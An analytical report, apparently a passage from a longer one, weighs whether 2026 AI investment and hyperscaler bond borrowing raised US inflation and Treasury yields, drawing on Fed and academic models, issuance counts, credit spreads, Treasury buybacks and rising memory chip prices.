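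Expectations of higher productivity can also raise inflation, because people who expect to be richer may spend more now, before the economy can produce more. Arellano and McKay doubted that many households reason this way about AI, but shareholders may spend more simply because their shares have already gained value. US shares rose 80% between ChatGPT's release and July 2026. McKay assumed that people spend about three cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth, which implied extra consumption worth 0.5% to 1% of GDP a year. That is at least half as much demand as the AI investment in the worked example, and less of it probably goes on imports. Neither summary of Wood's note mentions this effect, which would strengthen his case on inflation and doesn't depend on bond funding.

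Expectations could also lower demand and the neutral rate, because people who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more. The bond manager PIMCO found that a long-term real interest rate fell by a total of about 100 basis points on the 43 days since January 2023 when leading AI companies released important models. Over the whole period, the rate rose by about 100 basis points. PIMCO suggested precautionary saving and hopes for better government finances as possible reasons for the fall on release days.

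This counts against the view that AI must raise the neutral rate. But a model release mostly brings news about the technology, while orders for chips and electrical transformers, and the bonds that help pay for them, become public on other days. Americans also have not started to save more, and Horwich reported that the personal saving rate was close to its historical low.

### Formal models of the boom

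In March 2026 the economists Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan used the St. Louis Fed's model of the US economy to study how optimism about AI affects inflation. In the model, households and companies learn that productivity will be substantially higher in a year. Households spend more in anticipation of higher income, and companies invest a little more. Output and inflation rise, although the economy's capacity hasn't changed yet.

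Inflation and growth then depend on how the Fed responds and whether the expected productivity gain arrives. If the Fed raises rates and productivity improves on schedule, inflation falls back towards 2%. If the Fed keeps its rate constant, inflation rises by much more and stays above target even after productivity improves, because the improvement raises the neutral rate. If the productivity gain never comes, growth drops sharply while inflation stays high, because people have been spending in anticipation of output that did not arrive.

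These results support Wood's conclusion that AI can be inflationary in the near term and profitable for the economy later. They also confirm that the outcome depends heavily on the central bank. But most of the inflation in this model comes from household spending, and companies increase their investment only modestly, which is nearly the reverse of what Wood's summaries describe. The results are also a better guide to the direction of inflation than to its size, which depends on how large a gain people expect.

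*The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, an earlier paper by BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, also found that the effect depends on expectations. In their model, AI lowers inflation at first if its productivity gains come as a surprise, but raises it immediately if people fully anticipate them. Almost all stock market investors must have known about AI by 2026, which makes the second case more likely. Still, if AI turned out better than they expected, the surprise would push inflation down.

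Wachter and Wachter (2026) tried to infer AI's economic effects from the amount being spent on it. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a June 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (number 35290), they asked how much more productive AI would have to become for the hyperscalers' capital spending to break even.

They assumed that the $155 billion the five companies invested in 2022 was just enough to replace worn-out equipment. AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year in their model, so the companies must have owned $620 billion of it. Actual and forecast capex for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which is enough, after replacement, to raise the stock to about $1,670 billion, or 2.7 times its original size. In the model, companies want equipment in proportion to its productivity, so productivity in the AI sector must also rise by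 a factor of 2.7.

Wachter and Wachter then assumed a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. AI adds about 5% to GDP by 2030 if there is no further jump (a 25% chance), 20% if there is one (50%) and 58% if there are two (25%). For comparison, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years.

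The companies need the 2.7 figure to hold, but the paper acknowledges that executives may be wrong about AI, or that each may be building for a market only one of them can win. The calculation also assumes that a dollar of capex always buys the same amount of equipment. If chip prices rose faster than general prices, some of the spending bought less equipment than the model assumes, and the implied jump in productivity is too large.

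Interest rates rise in the paper because people who expect to be richer save less. The increase of about half a percentage point in the risk-free rate given in the abstract applies to the more dramatic outcomes. If investors are equally cautious, the 5% outcome raises the rate by less than 0.2 points. Faster growth would also make the federal debt easier to carry, which Wachter and Wachter think could reduce the increase in Treasury yields by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Treasury yields might therefore fall in the mildest case, which would be good for the bonds Wood told clients to avoid.

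The paper can't settle either of Wood's claims. Its model has no central bank or general price level, so it can't project inflation. To calculate how much companies invest, the paper assumes that global investors will supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, which rules out the competition with the Treasury that Wood described.

### The technology boom of the late 1990s

In the late 1990s American companies spent heavily on computers and telecoms networks, and by 2000 the economy was close to full employment. Wachter and Wachter put telecoms investment at about 1.5% of GDP at its peak. By their count, the five hyperscalers' capex was 1.2% of US GDP in 2025 and was on course for 2.4% in 2026, though the companies spend some of that money abroad. Investment in all equipment and software was on track to exceed its late-1990s share of GDP, according to PIMCO.

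Inflation stayed moderate for most of that boom. Consumer prices rose by 1.6% in 1998, 2.2% in 1999 and 3.4% in 2000. Much of the acceleration came from oil, whose price roughly tripled from its low in late 1998. Core inflation was 2.3% in 1998, 2.1% in 1999 and 2.4% in 2000.

Interest rates rose considerably more. The Fed raised its policy rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000. The IMF's *An Unchanged Outlook Masks Complex Forces as the Policy Landscape Shifts* (2025) describes this increase as necessary to contain inflationary pressure. The ten-year Treasury yield averaged about 5.3% in 1998 and 6.0% in 2000. This looks like the right-hand side of the table, with higher rates and little extra core inflation. Before 1999 the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, had resisted calls to raise rates because he believed computers were increasing the economy's capacity. Lenzu judges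 in Liberty Street Economics that Greenspan was right about productivity, but that this did not prevent the crash in technology shares.

The comparison favors the 1990s more than it appears to, because that boom had advantages the present one lacks. Computers got cheaper every year, whereas AI companies have driven memory prices up. The federal government ran budget surpluses from 1998 to 2001, so companies were not competing with a growing supply of Treasuries. The Asian crisis had also lowered the price of imports and oil. However, total investment rose as a share of GDP in the 1990s, while it has stayed flat in the current boom.

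Consumer price inflation fell to 1.6% in 2002, after the dot-com crash. In the St. Louis Fed's model, inflation stays high when the expected productivity gains don't arrive, but the gains of the 1990s were real, even though share prices had risen too far. If AI failed to raise productivity and AI share prices also collapsed, weak growth and high inflation would be possible, as in the model, though the collapse in share prices and AI investment would also remove much of the demand that had pushed prices up.

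## What bond-market data show about competition with the US Treasury

### How much AI companies borrowed

Published totals for AI borrowing in 2026 range from $132 billion to more than $680 billion. They cover different borrowers and kinds of debt, and end on different dates.

Wood's $223 billion is near the low end because it covers only the hyperscalers, and only their bonds. The fund manager Vanguard counted less, $132 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle up to 31 July (reproduced in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*). In the same month Goldman Sachs put the hyperscalers' total at $194 billion. Foreign currencies probably explain most of the gap, because Vanguard compared its total with the US investment-grade market and so presumably left out most foreign-currency bonds. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, the Invesco bond manager Matt Brill (2026) lists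 $63 billion of dollar bonds and about $36 billion in other currencies for Amazon, $45 billion and about $35 billion for Alphabet, and $25 billion of dollar bonds each for Meta and Oracle. Microsoft had sold none. These add up to $158 billion in dollars and $229 billion in all.

Tianfeng Securities, a Chinese broker, counted $228.8 billion for the five companies up to 8 October, almost the same as Brill's sum, according to Jinrongjie's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元* (2026). Wood's figure of $223 billion a month earlier is therefore credible. Bank of America counted only $182 billion by 29 October, according to *美银Hartnett* (Bu, 2026), a Chinese report on the bank's weekly note. That figure is probably lower because it covers only US corporate bonds, as the bank's count for 2025 did.

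Wood's total leaves out chipmakers, data-centre developers and companies that rent out computing power. *AI Is Taking Over The Bond Market Too* (Farran, 2026) reports that Nvidia and SpaceX each sold $25 billion of bonds in June. Goldman Sachs's wider count of AI-related debt stood at $489 billion by 22 July. *AI债务发行爆棚* (Zhongcaiwang, 2026) reports that the hyperscalers had issued about 40% of this directly. That is about $196 billion, close to the figure Wood used in July, so his number seems to be the hyperscalers' part of a total about two and a half times as large.

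Kitco News (2026) reported that Bloomberg's total for debt tied to the AI build-out had passed $400 billion by 21 September. In late November, Jinrongjie's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元* (2026) and EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gave a figure of $599 billion. Neither article identifies who compiled it. It may come from the same Bloomberg series, since it includes $80 billion for November, which implies a total of about $519 billion at the end of October.

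The largest total comes from the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November, which put debt for "advanced computing" at more than $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Fan (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*. The Fed included some bonds that companies sell privately to large institutions but excluded the most restricted private placements. The $599 billion includes private debt, so it isn't simply a subset of the Fed's total.

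Two other totals cover bonds from a wider group of companies. Jinrongjie's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026) reports that hyperscalers and data-centre developers had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier. EconoTimes describes the same amount as investment-grade bonds, but Jinrongjie's article gives it as part of a total that also includes high-yield bonds, which come from riskier companies. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reportedly counted about $330 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds by the middle of 2026. It is unclear which borrowers that count includes, but chipmakers such as Nvidia are probably among them, because hyperscalers and developers alone are unlikely to have sold that much by June.

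| Who counted | Borrowers and debt | Period in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, in Chief Investment Officer | Five hyperscalers, probably dollar bonds | To 31 July | $132 billion |
| Wood, probably from Goldman Sachs data | Hyperscalers, bonds | To early September | $223 billion |
| Tianfeng Securities, in Jinrongjie | Five hyperscalers, bonds | To 8 October | $228.8 billion |
| Kansas City Fed (second-hand) | AI-related companies, investment-grade bonds | To mid-2026 | $330 billion |
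| Unnamed, in Jinrongjie | Hyperscalers and data-centre developers, all bonds | To late October | $368 billion |
| Bloomberg, in Kitco News | Debt tied to the AI build-out | To 21 September | Over $400 billion |
| Unnamed, in EconoTimes | AI-related bonds, loans and private debt | To late November | $599 billion |
| Federal Reserve, in Fan | "Advanced computing" debt, public and some private | To October | Over $680 billion |

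All these totals leave out commitments that do not yet count as debt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, puts these commitments, which include leases, contracts and guarantees, at $3 trillion across seven companies. A lease on an unbuilt data centre does not compete with Treasuries for investors' money today, although the landlord may have to borrow to build it.

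Reports also differ on total corporate bond issuance. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* puts US investment-grade issuance up to July at $1.36 trillion, citing the industry association SIFMA. Ma gives $1.7 trillion for the same market and period, citing the strategist Ed Yardeni. Both report growth of about 27%.

The lower figure is the better one to use, because the larger one is probably a total for all corporate bonds, including high-yield ones. Serrari Group, a less established source, puts that wider total at $1.68 trillion by mid-August, also up by nearly 27%. Yardeni expected investment-grade issuance to exceed $2 trillion for the year, which would be a low forecast if it had already reached $1.7 trillion in July. Vanguard's $132 billion was 11% of investment-grade supply, which implies a market of about $1.2 trillion.

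### The Dallas Fed's study

How much AI companies compete with the Treasury depends on the maturities of their bonds as well as the total they issue. In February 2026, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas tried to measure the interest-rate risk that AI borrowing adds. *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates* describes three ways in which this borrowing adds to duration supply.

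AI companies compete with the Treasury most directly by selling long-term bonds. Wall Street forecasts at the time centred on $300 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds for 2026. The researchers estimated that these would carry as much interest-rate risk as up to $360 billion of ten-year bonds, or about an eighth of the interest-rate risk from the Treasury's own sales. The ratio of 1.2 between the two dollar amounts implies an average maturity of 12 or 13 years.

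AI companies can also add duration without selling a bond. Private lenders usually charge a floating interest rate, but the owner of a data centre would rather know its costs for many years. It can take the floating-rate loan and enter an interest-rate swap, in which it pays a bank a fixed rate and receives a floating one. The bank then receives fixed payments for years, much like the owner of a long-term bond, and looks for someone to take over the risk. Market participants told the researchers that such swaps may have supplied $50 billion or more in ten-year equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. The estimate is anecdotal, and nobody publishes a count.

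The remaining way AI bonds could compete with Treasuries is by displacing bonds from financial companies. These companies sold about 38% of US investment-grade bonds in 2025, and most of them prefer to pay floating rates. A bank that sells a ten-year bond typically swaps its fixed payments for floating ones. The bond's buyer takes on interest-rate risk, but the swap removes about the same amount from other investors, often hedge funds that own Treasuries, so the sale adds almost no duration overall. An AI company keeps its fixed payments, so if an insurer buys an Alphabet bond instead of a bank's bond, the amount of corporate debt stays the same but investors as a group have more duration to hold.

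This last channel matters because the Treasury could face more competition even if AI companies only take lenders away from other companies, as one objection to Wood suggests they may. Jinrongjie reported in October that financial companies' share of corporate bond sales had fallen to its lowest in at least ten years, which is some sign of displacement. But the share may have fallen because the market grew, while banks sold as many bonds as before.

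De Vere and colleagues then looked for traces of AI borrowing in two gaps between market interest rates. The first is the slope, the thirty-year Treasury yield minus the ten-year yield, which should rise whenever investors have to hold more long-term debt of any kind. The second is the thirty-year Treasury yield minus the fixed rate on a thirty-year swap, which should rise when the Treasury sells more bonds and fall when data-centre owners arrange more swaps. A rise in the slope without a matching rise in the second gap would therefore suggest that the extra duration comes from outside the Treasury.

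To separate this from other market movements, the researchers measured how strongly each gap moved with three common estimates of the ten-year term premium. The slope had become more sensitive to all three. The gap between Treasury yields and swap rates had become less sensitive to two and slightly more sensitive to the third. The researchers concluded that this was the pattern to expect if AI financing was adding duration.

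The test is valuable because it is designed to separate the effects of AI borrowing from those of federal deficits, which most of the arguments about yields in 2026 did not do. Its results are suggestive at best. One of the three measures moved the wrong way, and all three come from models. Looser rules that let banks hold more Treasuries could also lower Treasury yields relative to swap rates. The study predates most of the bonds in Wood's count and does not estimate how much AI borrowing raised yields.

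### An estimate in basis points

Research on earlier changes in bond supply offers a rough way to estimate the effect on yields from the Dallas Fed's figure. Much of this research is about the Federal Reserve's bond purchases after 2008, which reduced the amount of duration investors held. Selling new bonds should do the reverse. John Williams, then president of the San Francisco Fed, reviewed these studies in 2014 and concluded that $600 billion of purchases lowered the ten-year Treasury yield by about 15 to 25 basis points.

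The Fed's $600 billion programme of 2010–11 bought bonds with an average duration of five to six years, when a ten-year Treasury had a duration of about 8.6 years. It therefore removed the equivalent of roughly $385 billion in ten-year Treasuries, or 2.6% of US GDP at the time. Dividing 15 to 25 basis points by 2.6 gives about 6 to 10 basis points for each 1% of GDP. The Dallas Fed's $360 billion is about 1.1% of a GDP of $32 trillion, so it should raise the ten-year yield by about 7 to 11 basis points.

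The Congressional Budget Office assumes a much smaller effect in its projections, with interest rates rising about 2 basis points for each percentage-point increase in the ratio of federal debt to GDP. If AI bonds have the same effect as federal debt, $300 billion of them would raise rates by only about 2 basis points. This probably understates the effect because the rule ignores the bonds' long maturities.

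Both results depend on the $300 billion forecast, which turned out too low. The table also shows the calculation for the Fed's $680 billion and for a case in which investors look three years ahead. Jinrongjie's October article cites a Bloomberg Intelligence projection that hyperscalers and newer cloud companies will invest almost $4.5 trillion over the next three years. If they borrow a third of that, roughly the share Goldman Sachs expected for the hyperscalers, they will borrow about $1.5 trillion.

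| New AI debt | In ten-year equivalents | Rise in yields, by the budget office's rule | Rise in yields, by the studies of Fed purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $360 billion | 2 basis points | 7–11 basis points |
| $680 billion | $816 billion | 4 basis points | 15–25 basis points |
| $1.5 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 9 basis points | 33–55 basis points |

The second row probably overstates the effect of borrowing in 2026 because it assumes that all $680 billion has the long maturities of the Dallas Fed's bonds. The total includes shorter debt, and some of it would have been borrowed without the AI boom. The Fed's purchases may also have lowered yields partly by persuading investors that its policy rate would stay low, and a bond sale by Amazon doesn't reverse that expectation. On the other hand, investment-grade issuance up to July was 27%, or about $290 billion, higher than a year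 earlier, so AI companies didn't just replace other borrowers.

The third row is the most favorable to Wood's argument. Investors who expect years of heavy borrowing should demand higher yields now, before the companies sell the bonds. Forecasts had risen a lot since January, when Barclays expected the five hyperscalers to issue $140 billion in all of 2026, according to Reuters' *US Corporate Bond Issues to Jump to $2.46 Trillion* (2026). By early September, Wood's total was already about 60% above that. But the row assumes that every dollar of borrowing was a surprise and that no other company borrows less as yields rise.

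A reasonable estimate is that AI borrowing had added 5 to 25 basis points to Treasury yields by the autumn. The thirty-year yield rose about half a percentage point, from around 4.8% at the end of 2025 to a peak of 5.31% in August, so AI borrowing could explain between a tenth and half of that rise. The estimates are for ten-year yields, and thirty-year yields may respond more because so many of the new bonds have very long maturities.

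By the Dallas Fed's figures, the government supplied about eight times as much duration as the expected AI bonds. Even with $680 billion of equally long AI debt, it supplied three and a half times as much. These ratios don't depend on exactly how yields respond. The gap in supply growth is smaller, because some of the Treasury's new bonds only replace duration that older bonds lose as they approach maturity.

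An October statistic that suggests the opposite is misleading. Jinrongjie reported that bond sales by hyperscalers and data-centre developers had increased by twice as much as sales by governments worldwide. The same data rank Amazon fourth among the world's bond issuers, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy and ahead of France and Britain. But Amazon had sold about $99 billion of bonds, far less than France or the US Treasury borrows in a year, so the ranking appears to leave out ordinary government auctions, which is how the Treasury sells its bonds.

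### Yardeni, MSCI and credit spreads

On 24 August Ed Yardeni argued that steady credit spreads showed AI companies were crowding out the Treasury. A large supply of new corporate bonds would normally force companies to offer a larger premium over Treasury yields. According to Ma, investors wanted AI bonds so much that the premium had barely grown, and Treasury yields had to rise instead.

Ten days later the index provider MSCI drew nearly the opposite conclusion. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) pointed out that spreads on many hyperscalers' bonds had been rising since the autumn of 2025 towards those of ordinary investment-grade companies. The cost of credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a company's default, had risen even more. As AI bonds become less like Treasuries, fewer investors treat the two as substitutes, so they compete less directly.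 MSCI allowed that AI borrowing might still be large enough to raise yields on all debt.

The published data fit Yardeni's account of spreads for one group of companies and MSCI's for another. Across the investment-grade market, spreads stayed low. Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* found them slightly above January's lows, which were the lowest since the 2008 financial crisis, and still in the lowest quarter on record. Fan writes that the Fed reported in November that Treasury yields had risen markedly since its previous report, while investment-grade spreads had changed little. At the end of November, Brill put those spreads in the high 70s of basis points.

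Yardeni was right that corporate spreads in general had hardly moved, but wrong to say so of AI bonds. MSCI has better evidence on the hyperscalers. Gillum's *AI's New Frontier* shows that spreads on technology bonds had widened relative to the market by 26 May, three months before Yardeni's note. In an October note, a month after his original warning, Wood put the widening at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at 13 to 16 basis points since early June. A July warning from the rating agency S&P Global, which Ma quotes in the same article as Yardeni's argument, also supports MSCI's finding.

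Part of the disagreement may also come from the use of different benchmarks. Yardeni compared corporate yields with Treasury yields, and MSCI compared five-year bonds with swap rates. If heavy federal borrowing pushes a Treasury yield up by 10 basis points relative to the swap rate, and Alphabet's yield rises by the same amount, Alphabet's spread over Treasuries stays the same while its spread over swaps grows by 10 basis points. The price of default insurance has also risen, which suggests that the benchmarks don't explain all of the disagreement. But banks buy this insurance to stay within their limits on lending to a single company, so its price can rise simply because they are doing more business with hyperscalers.

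Even accurate spreads can't show how much AI companies raised Treasury yields. If an oil shock raises the ten-year Treasury yield by 50 basis points, Alphabet also has to pay about 50 basis points more, and its spread hardly changes. Spreads would be stable even if oil, deficits or the Fed had caused the whole rise in Treasury yields, so Yardeni's conclusion doesn't follow from stable spreads.

MSCI's argument is also incomplete, because it covers only why AI debt might compete less with Treasuries in future. Even the increase Wood reported in October is too small to have made Alphabet's bonds a different kind of investment. MSCI itself noted that many funds follow an index containing both Treasuries and corporate bonds, which compete directly in those funds.

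The maturity of the bonds makes a larger difference. In the podcast with Patterson, Mallaby compared two Meta bonds. One with a duration of about four years yielded about 41 basis points more than a Treasury, while one maturing in 2066 yielded 140 to 180 basis points more than the thirty-year Treasury. By MSCI's logic, Meta's short-term bonds should compete closely with Treasuries and its long-term bonds much less. Wood's claim was about long-term capital, where Meta's bonds and Treasuries are least alike. Still, insurers and pension funds that need long-term income may accept Meta's risk for an extra 1.5 percentage points of yield.

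Records of who bought which bonds are more useful than spreads. Axios reported Yardeni's finding that private foreign investors had bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds and $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds over twelve months. Companies and the Treasury were evidently borrowing from the same group of investors. But the figures don't show that these investors would have bought more Treasuries if Amazon and Alphabet had sold fewer bonds. Some might have bought shares instead, or kept their money in their own countries.

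Yulia Alekseeva of MissionSquare Investments told Axios that the corporate market is too small to absorb a full move out of Treasuries, and that institutions usually face limits on the credit risk they may take. Gillum calculated that technology bonds made up less than 2.5% of a broad US bond index, but the asset manager Guggenheim put their share of long-term corporate bonds above 20%, according to Kitco News.

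### The Treasury's buybacks

The Treasury's enlarged buybacks of August 2026 were nearly a test of whether the supply of long-term debt was driving yields. They would take more long-term bonds out of the market, and Bessent also suggested that AI companies sell medium-term bonds instead. If supply was the cause, both should have helped lower yields.

A buyback doesn't reduce federal debt, since the Treasury has to find the money. Patterson described two ways to raise it. The Treasury could sell more short-term debt, which would shorten the average maturity of its debt. Or it could draw on its account at the Federal Reserve, which held just under $1 trillion, and refill the account later by selling new debt. Either way, investors hold less duration for a while, and the government still has to fund its deficit.

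The first fall in yields was brief. UBS's *Treasury pressure* reported that the thirty-year yield was back at around 5.25% by the end of the week, about 5 basis points below its high. The dollar lost almost 1% over the same week. Yields fell again the following week. By the eve of the Fed's Jackson Hole conference, the thirty-year yield was about 16 basis points below its peak and the ten-year yield about 9, according to UBS's *Bond markets are repricing more than inflation*.

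One would expect a programme aimed at the longest bonds to lower thirty-year yields more than shorter-term yields. But Brent crude also fell by about 7.4% that week as tension between the United States and Iran eased, and UBS attributed the lower yields to both the programme and the fall in oil prices.

The thirty-year yield initially fell by more than 11 basis points on the announcement, which is too much for the change in supply alone to explain. Doubling the buybacks would remove perhaps an extra $72 billion of long-term bonds a year. Even if all of them were thirty-year bonds, that would be about $144 billion in ten-year equivalents, which by the earlier calculation should lower yields by 3 to 4 basis points. Investors probably took the announcement as a hint that the Treasury would do much more, and then became less sure.

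Some Treasury yields rose to their highest since 2002 while the larger buybacks were under way in the autumn, according to Jinrongjie's October article. The buybacks may have kept yields from rising further, but they did not bring long-term yields down. This fits Wood's view that the Treasury would struggle to contain yields. It is weak evidence on whether AI companies caused the rise, because the Fed had also raised its policy rate in September and oil was expensive again.

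### Bond sales and borrowing costs in October and November

Some AI borrowers had to pay considerably more after Wood's September note, but investors had begun to ask for extra yield earlier in the year. At that time, new bonds from hyperscalers typically offered about 12 basis points more than comparable existing bonds, a difference called the new-issue concession. Gillum put the average concession for the whole market at about 2.5 basis points.

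By October the strain was greatest among weaker companies. US data-centre developers were paying up to 7.2% on investment-grade bonds and up to 10% on high-yield bonds, according to Jinrongjie. High-yield bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell sharply that month and unsettled the wider credit market. Insurance against default by Meta or Oracle also became much more expensive. Bu reports that long-term bonds from Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia generally yielded 6% to 8%, and that US technology bonds had underperformed other investment-grade bonds by the most in 30 years.

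Brill noticed that lenders had also become stricter about terms. They wanted faster repayment, stronger protection in leases and more collateral, and they preferred finished data centres to ones still under construction.

AI companies kept borrowing despite higher costs. By November 29, they had raised $80 billion worldwide that month, the second-highest monthly total of 2026 after June's $115 billion. Morgan Stanley had expected a busy November after two uneven months, partly because companies with large investment plans could not easily wait.

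This persistence supports Wood's argument more than the higher costs do. Bessent had called corporate issuance in the AI boom "almost yield-agnostic", meaning that companies hardly cared what they paid because they expected such high returns. When one group keeps borrowing as yields rise, others have to cut back or pay more. The government rarely cuts back, because Congress sets spending and taxes without much regard to bond yields. Home buyers and smaller companies do cut back, so higher yields need not bring higher inflation.

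However, the timing of the bond sales doesn't closely match the path of Treasury yields. AI borrowing peaked in June, but the thirty-year yield first peaked in August, and some Treasury yields went even higher in October, after two months of uneven corporate issuance. Investors may anticipate future bond sales, so the mismatch doesn't rule out an effect, but it does suggest that other news was moving yields from month to month.

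Brill expected the hyperscalers to need to keep borrowing for at least another year. He estimated that in 2027 they would spend about $200 billion more cash than they brought in, counting capital spending, and that their borrowing could start to fall in 2028.

### Other reasons for high Treasury yields

Federal borrowing is the most obvious alternative explanation for the rise in yields. The deficit was close to $2 trillion a year, about nine times Wood's total for hyperscaler bonds. But it had also been very large in 2025, and a steady deficit explains high yields better than a sudden rise. Under the budget office's rule, a $2 trillion deficit adds only 2 to 4 basis points to interest rates in a year, because it raises federal debt by only one or two percentage points relative to a growing GDP. If that rule is a reason to dismiss AI borrowing, it is also a reason to dismiss one more year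 of deficits. Deficits can still move yields quickly if investors stop believing that Congress will ever reduce them, and Mallaby ranked deficits, inflation and uncertain policy ahead of AI debt as causes of the August peak.

Oil prices explain the timing better. Yields eased in late August as crude prices fell. On 10 September an attack shut Saudi Arabia's East–West pipeline, and oil was still close to $100 a barrel on the 21st, according to Kitco News. Expensive oil raises yields mainly because investors expect more inflation and higher policy rates. But it should affect short-term yields at least as much as thirty-year yields, so it explains less convincingly why long-term yields in particular stayed high.

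The Federal Reserve contributed by raising its policy rate on 16 September, for the first time in three years. Under Kevin Warsh it had also given investors less guidance about its plans, and UBS thought this uncertainty made them demand more compensation for holding long-term bonds. Investors were also considering that the Fed might reduce its own bond holdings, which would leave them with more interest-rate risk.

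Mark Wilson of Goldman Sachs gave the Fed a smaller role, calling it "more passenger than driver" in early August, according to Long in *高盛旗帜鲜明*, a Chinese report on Wilson's weekly note. Wilson blamed competition for capital, but he listed defence, power grids, new factories and governments' own interest bills as competitors alongside AI. His argument supports the idea that capital had become scarce, but it doesn't show that AI companies were the main reason.

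Government borrowing costs were also rising in most of the other large rich economies, Axios noted. Competition between Alphabet and the Treasury within the US can't explain that. Hyperscalers did borrow about $71 billion in foreign currencies by Brill's count, and investors move money between countries, so AI borrowing could have raised yields abroad somewhat. But France's bonds were falling in October for reasons specific to France, and oil and public debt were problems in many countries.

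Weaker demand from foreign central banks may have made all these pressures worse. These banks hold Treasuries as reserves and care relatively little about the yield. Axios reported that they had become less willing to buy, which left more of the market to hedge funds. UBS described the same shift, from central banks to private investors who pay closer attention to price. The studies of the Fed's bond purchases mostly cover a time when foreign central banks were buying Treasuries heavily. If today's buyers need a larger increase in yield to take on more bonds, each dollar of AI debt or of the deficit raises yields more than those studies imply.

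## What price data show about chips, electricity and construction

Wood argued that AI companies use up chips, power and labour that others also want. If he is right, their prices should rise before consumer prices in general. The prices of all three did rise, but by very different amounts, and households paid for only part of the increase.

### Why memory became so expensive

Memory chip prices rose the most. The main kinds are DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. Large buyers mostly pay contract prices, which they renegotiate every quarter. Contract prices had already jumped about 50% in late 2025, as Wood noted in January. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), citing the research firm TrendForce, puts later DRAM increases at about 80% in the second quarter of 2026, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. TrendForce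 took the 20% from press reports. Its own forecast for the fourth quarter was 10% to 15%, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Even on that forecast, DRAM that cost $100 in the first quarter would cost $280 to $290 in the fourth.

Estimates over longer periods vary more. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat*, an Associated Press article, that JPMorgan's economists expected some memory chips to cost up to 400% more at the end of 2026 than in 2024. In July Megan Peters, an economist at Goldman Sachs, wrote that some prices had risen more than tenfold since early 2025. The two banks probably looked at different chips, and prices for immediate delivery swing more than contract prices.

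AI raises the price of laptop memory because the memory for both is made in the same factories. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacked DRAM chips that use roughly three times as much silicon as ordinary DRAM of the same capacity. Data centres also need large amounts of ordinary server memory. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (Su, 2026), a Taiwanese report on TrendForce's research, says that manufacturers keep moving capacity from PCs and phones to servers, where profits are higher. Phone makers have cut production because memory costs so much, and they still cannot get all the memory they want.

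Some of the demand comes from PC makers, who are buying heavily despite weak sales because they expect a worse shortage in 2027, according to Su. Suppliers are also holding back supply. Industry sources expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less DRAM over the next two to three quarters, according to *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026). Three companies make nearly all the world's DRAM, so market power may add to the scarcity. New factories will take years. Micron's giant plant in New York state should not start producing chips until 2030, according to *U.S. Inflation* (Feltmate and Kim, 2026), an analysis for the Canadian bank TD.

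Higher memory prices also change what the capex figures mean. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies worldwide would raise their capex by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027. Memory would account for 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 these companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, including $93 on memory, and $297 in 2027, including $202 on memory. Spending on everything else would fall from $105 in 2026 to $95 in 2027.

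On these forecasts, memory accounts for all the growth in capex in 2027, and higher prices are a large part of that. Paying three times as much for the same chip uses no extra labour or power, and the extra money goes to memory manufacturers, mostly in Korea. Wood's argument depends on how many real resources AI is taking from others, and rising capex is therefore a poor measure of that.

Memory should also add less to inflation in 2027, even if it stays expensive. In November TrendForce forecast DRAM price increases of 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second, and at most 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Those increases compound to between 8% and 31% over the year.

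### Computers, phones and games consoles

Device makers absorbed some of the cost early in the year, as Wood observed in January, but by the summer they were passing it on. In June Apple raised the prices of laptops and iPads by about 15% to 25%, and a top MacBook rose from $1,699 to $1,999. Apple blamed data centres and said it had "never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly". Microsoft and Dell also announced increases, and Rugaber reported higher prices for games consoles and smartphones. Memory for upgrading a computer had risen from $100 to $300 in six months, according to The Business Times' *AI boom drives memory chip prices to ‘insane’ levels in US* (2026).

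Official price indices also rose, though less than memory prices. Between December and July, consumer prices rose by 8.6% for computers and peripherals and by more than 20% for computer software and accessories, according to Feltmate and Kim. The accessories include flash drives, which are mostly memory. Hoenig (2026) reported in *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* that the annual increase for software and accessories was a record 14.5% in May and a new record of 17% in June.

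Feltmate and Kim also compared prices along the supply chain. From January to July, the price of imported computer goods rose by about 14%, retailers' margins on them by 15% and the price consumers paid for such equipment by 15%. Retailers evidently kept roughly the same percentage markup, so consumers paid for both the more expensive memory and a larger dollar margin on each computer.

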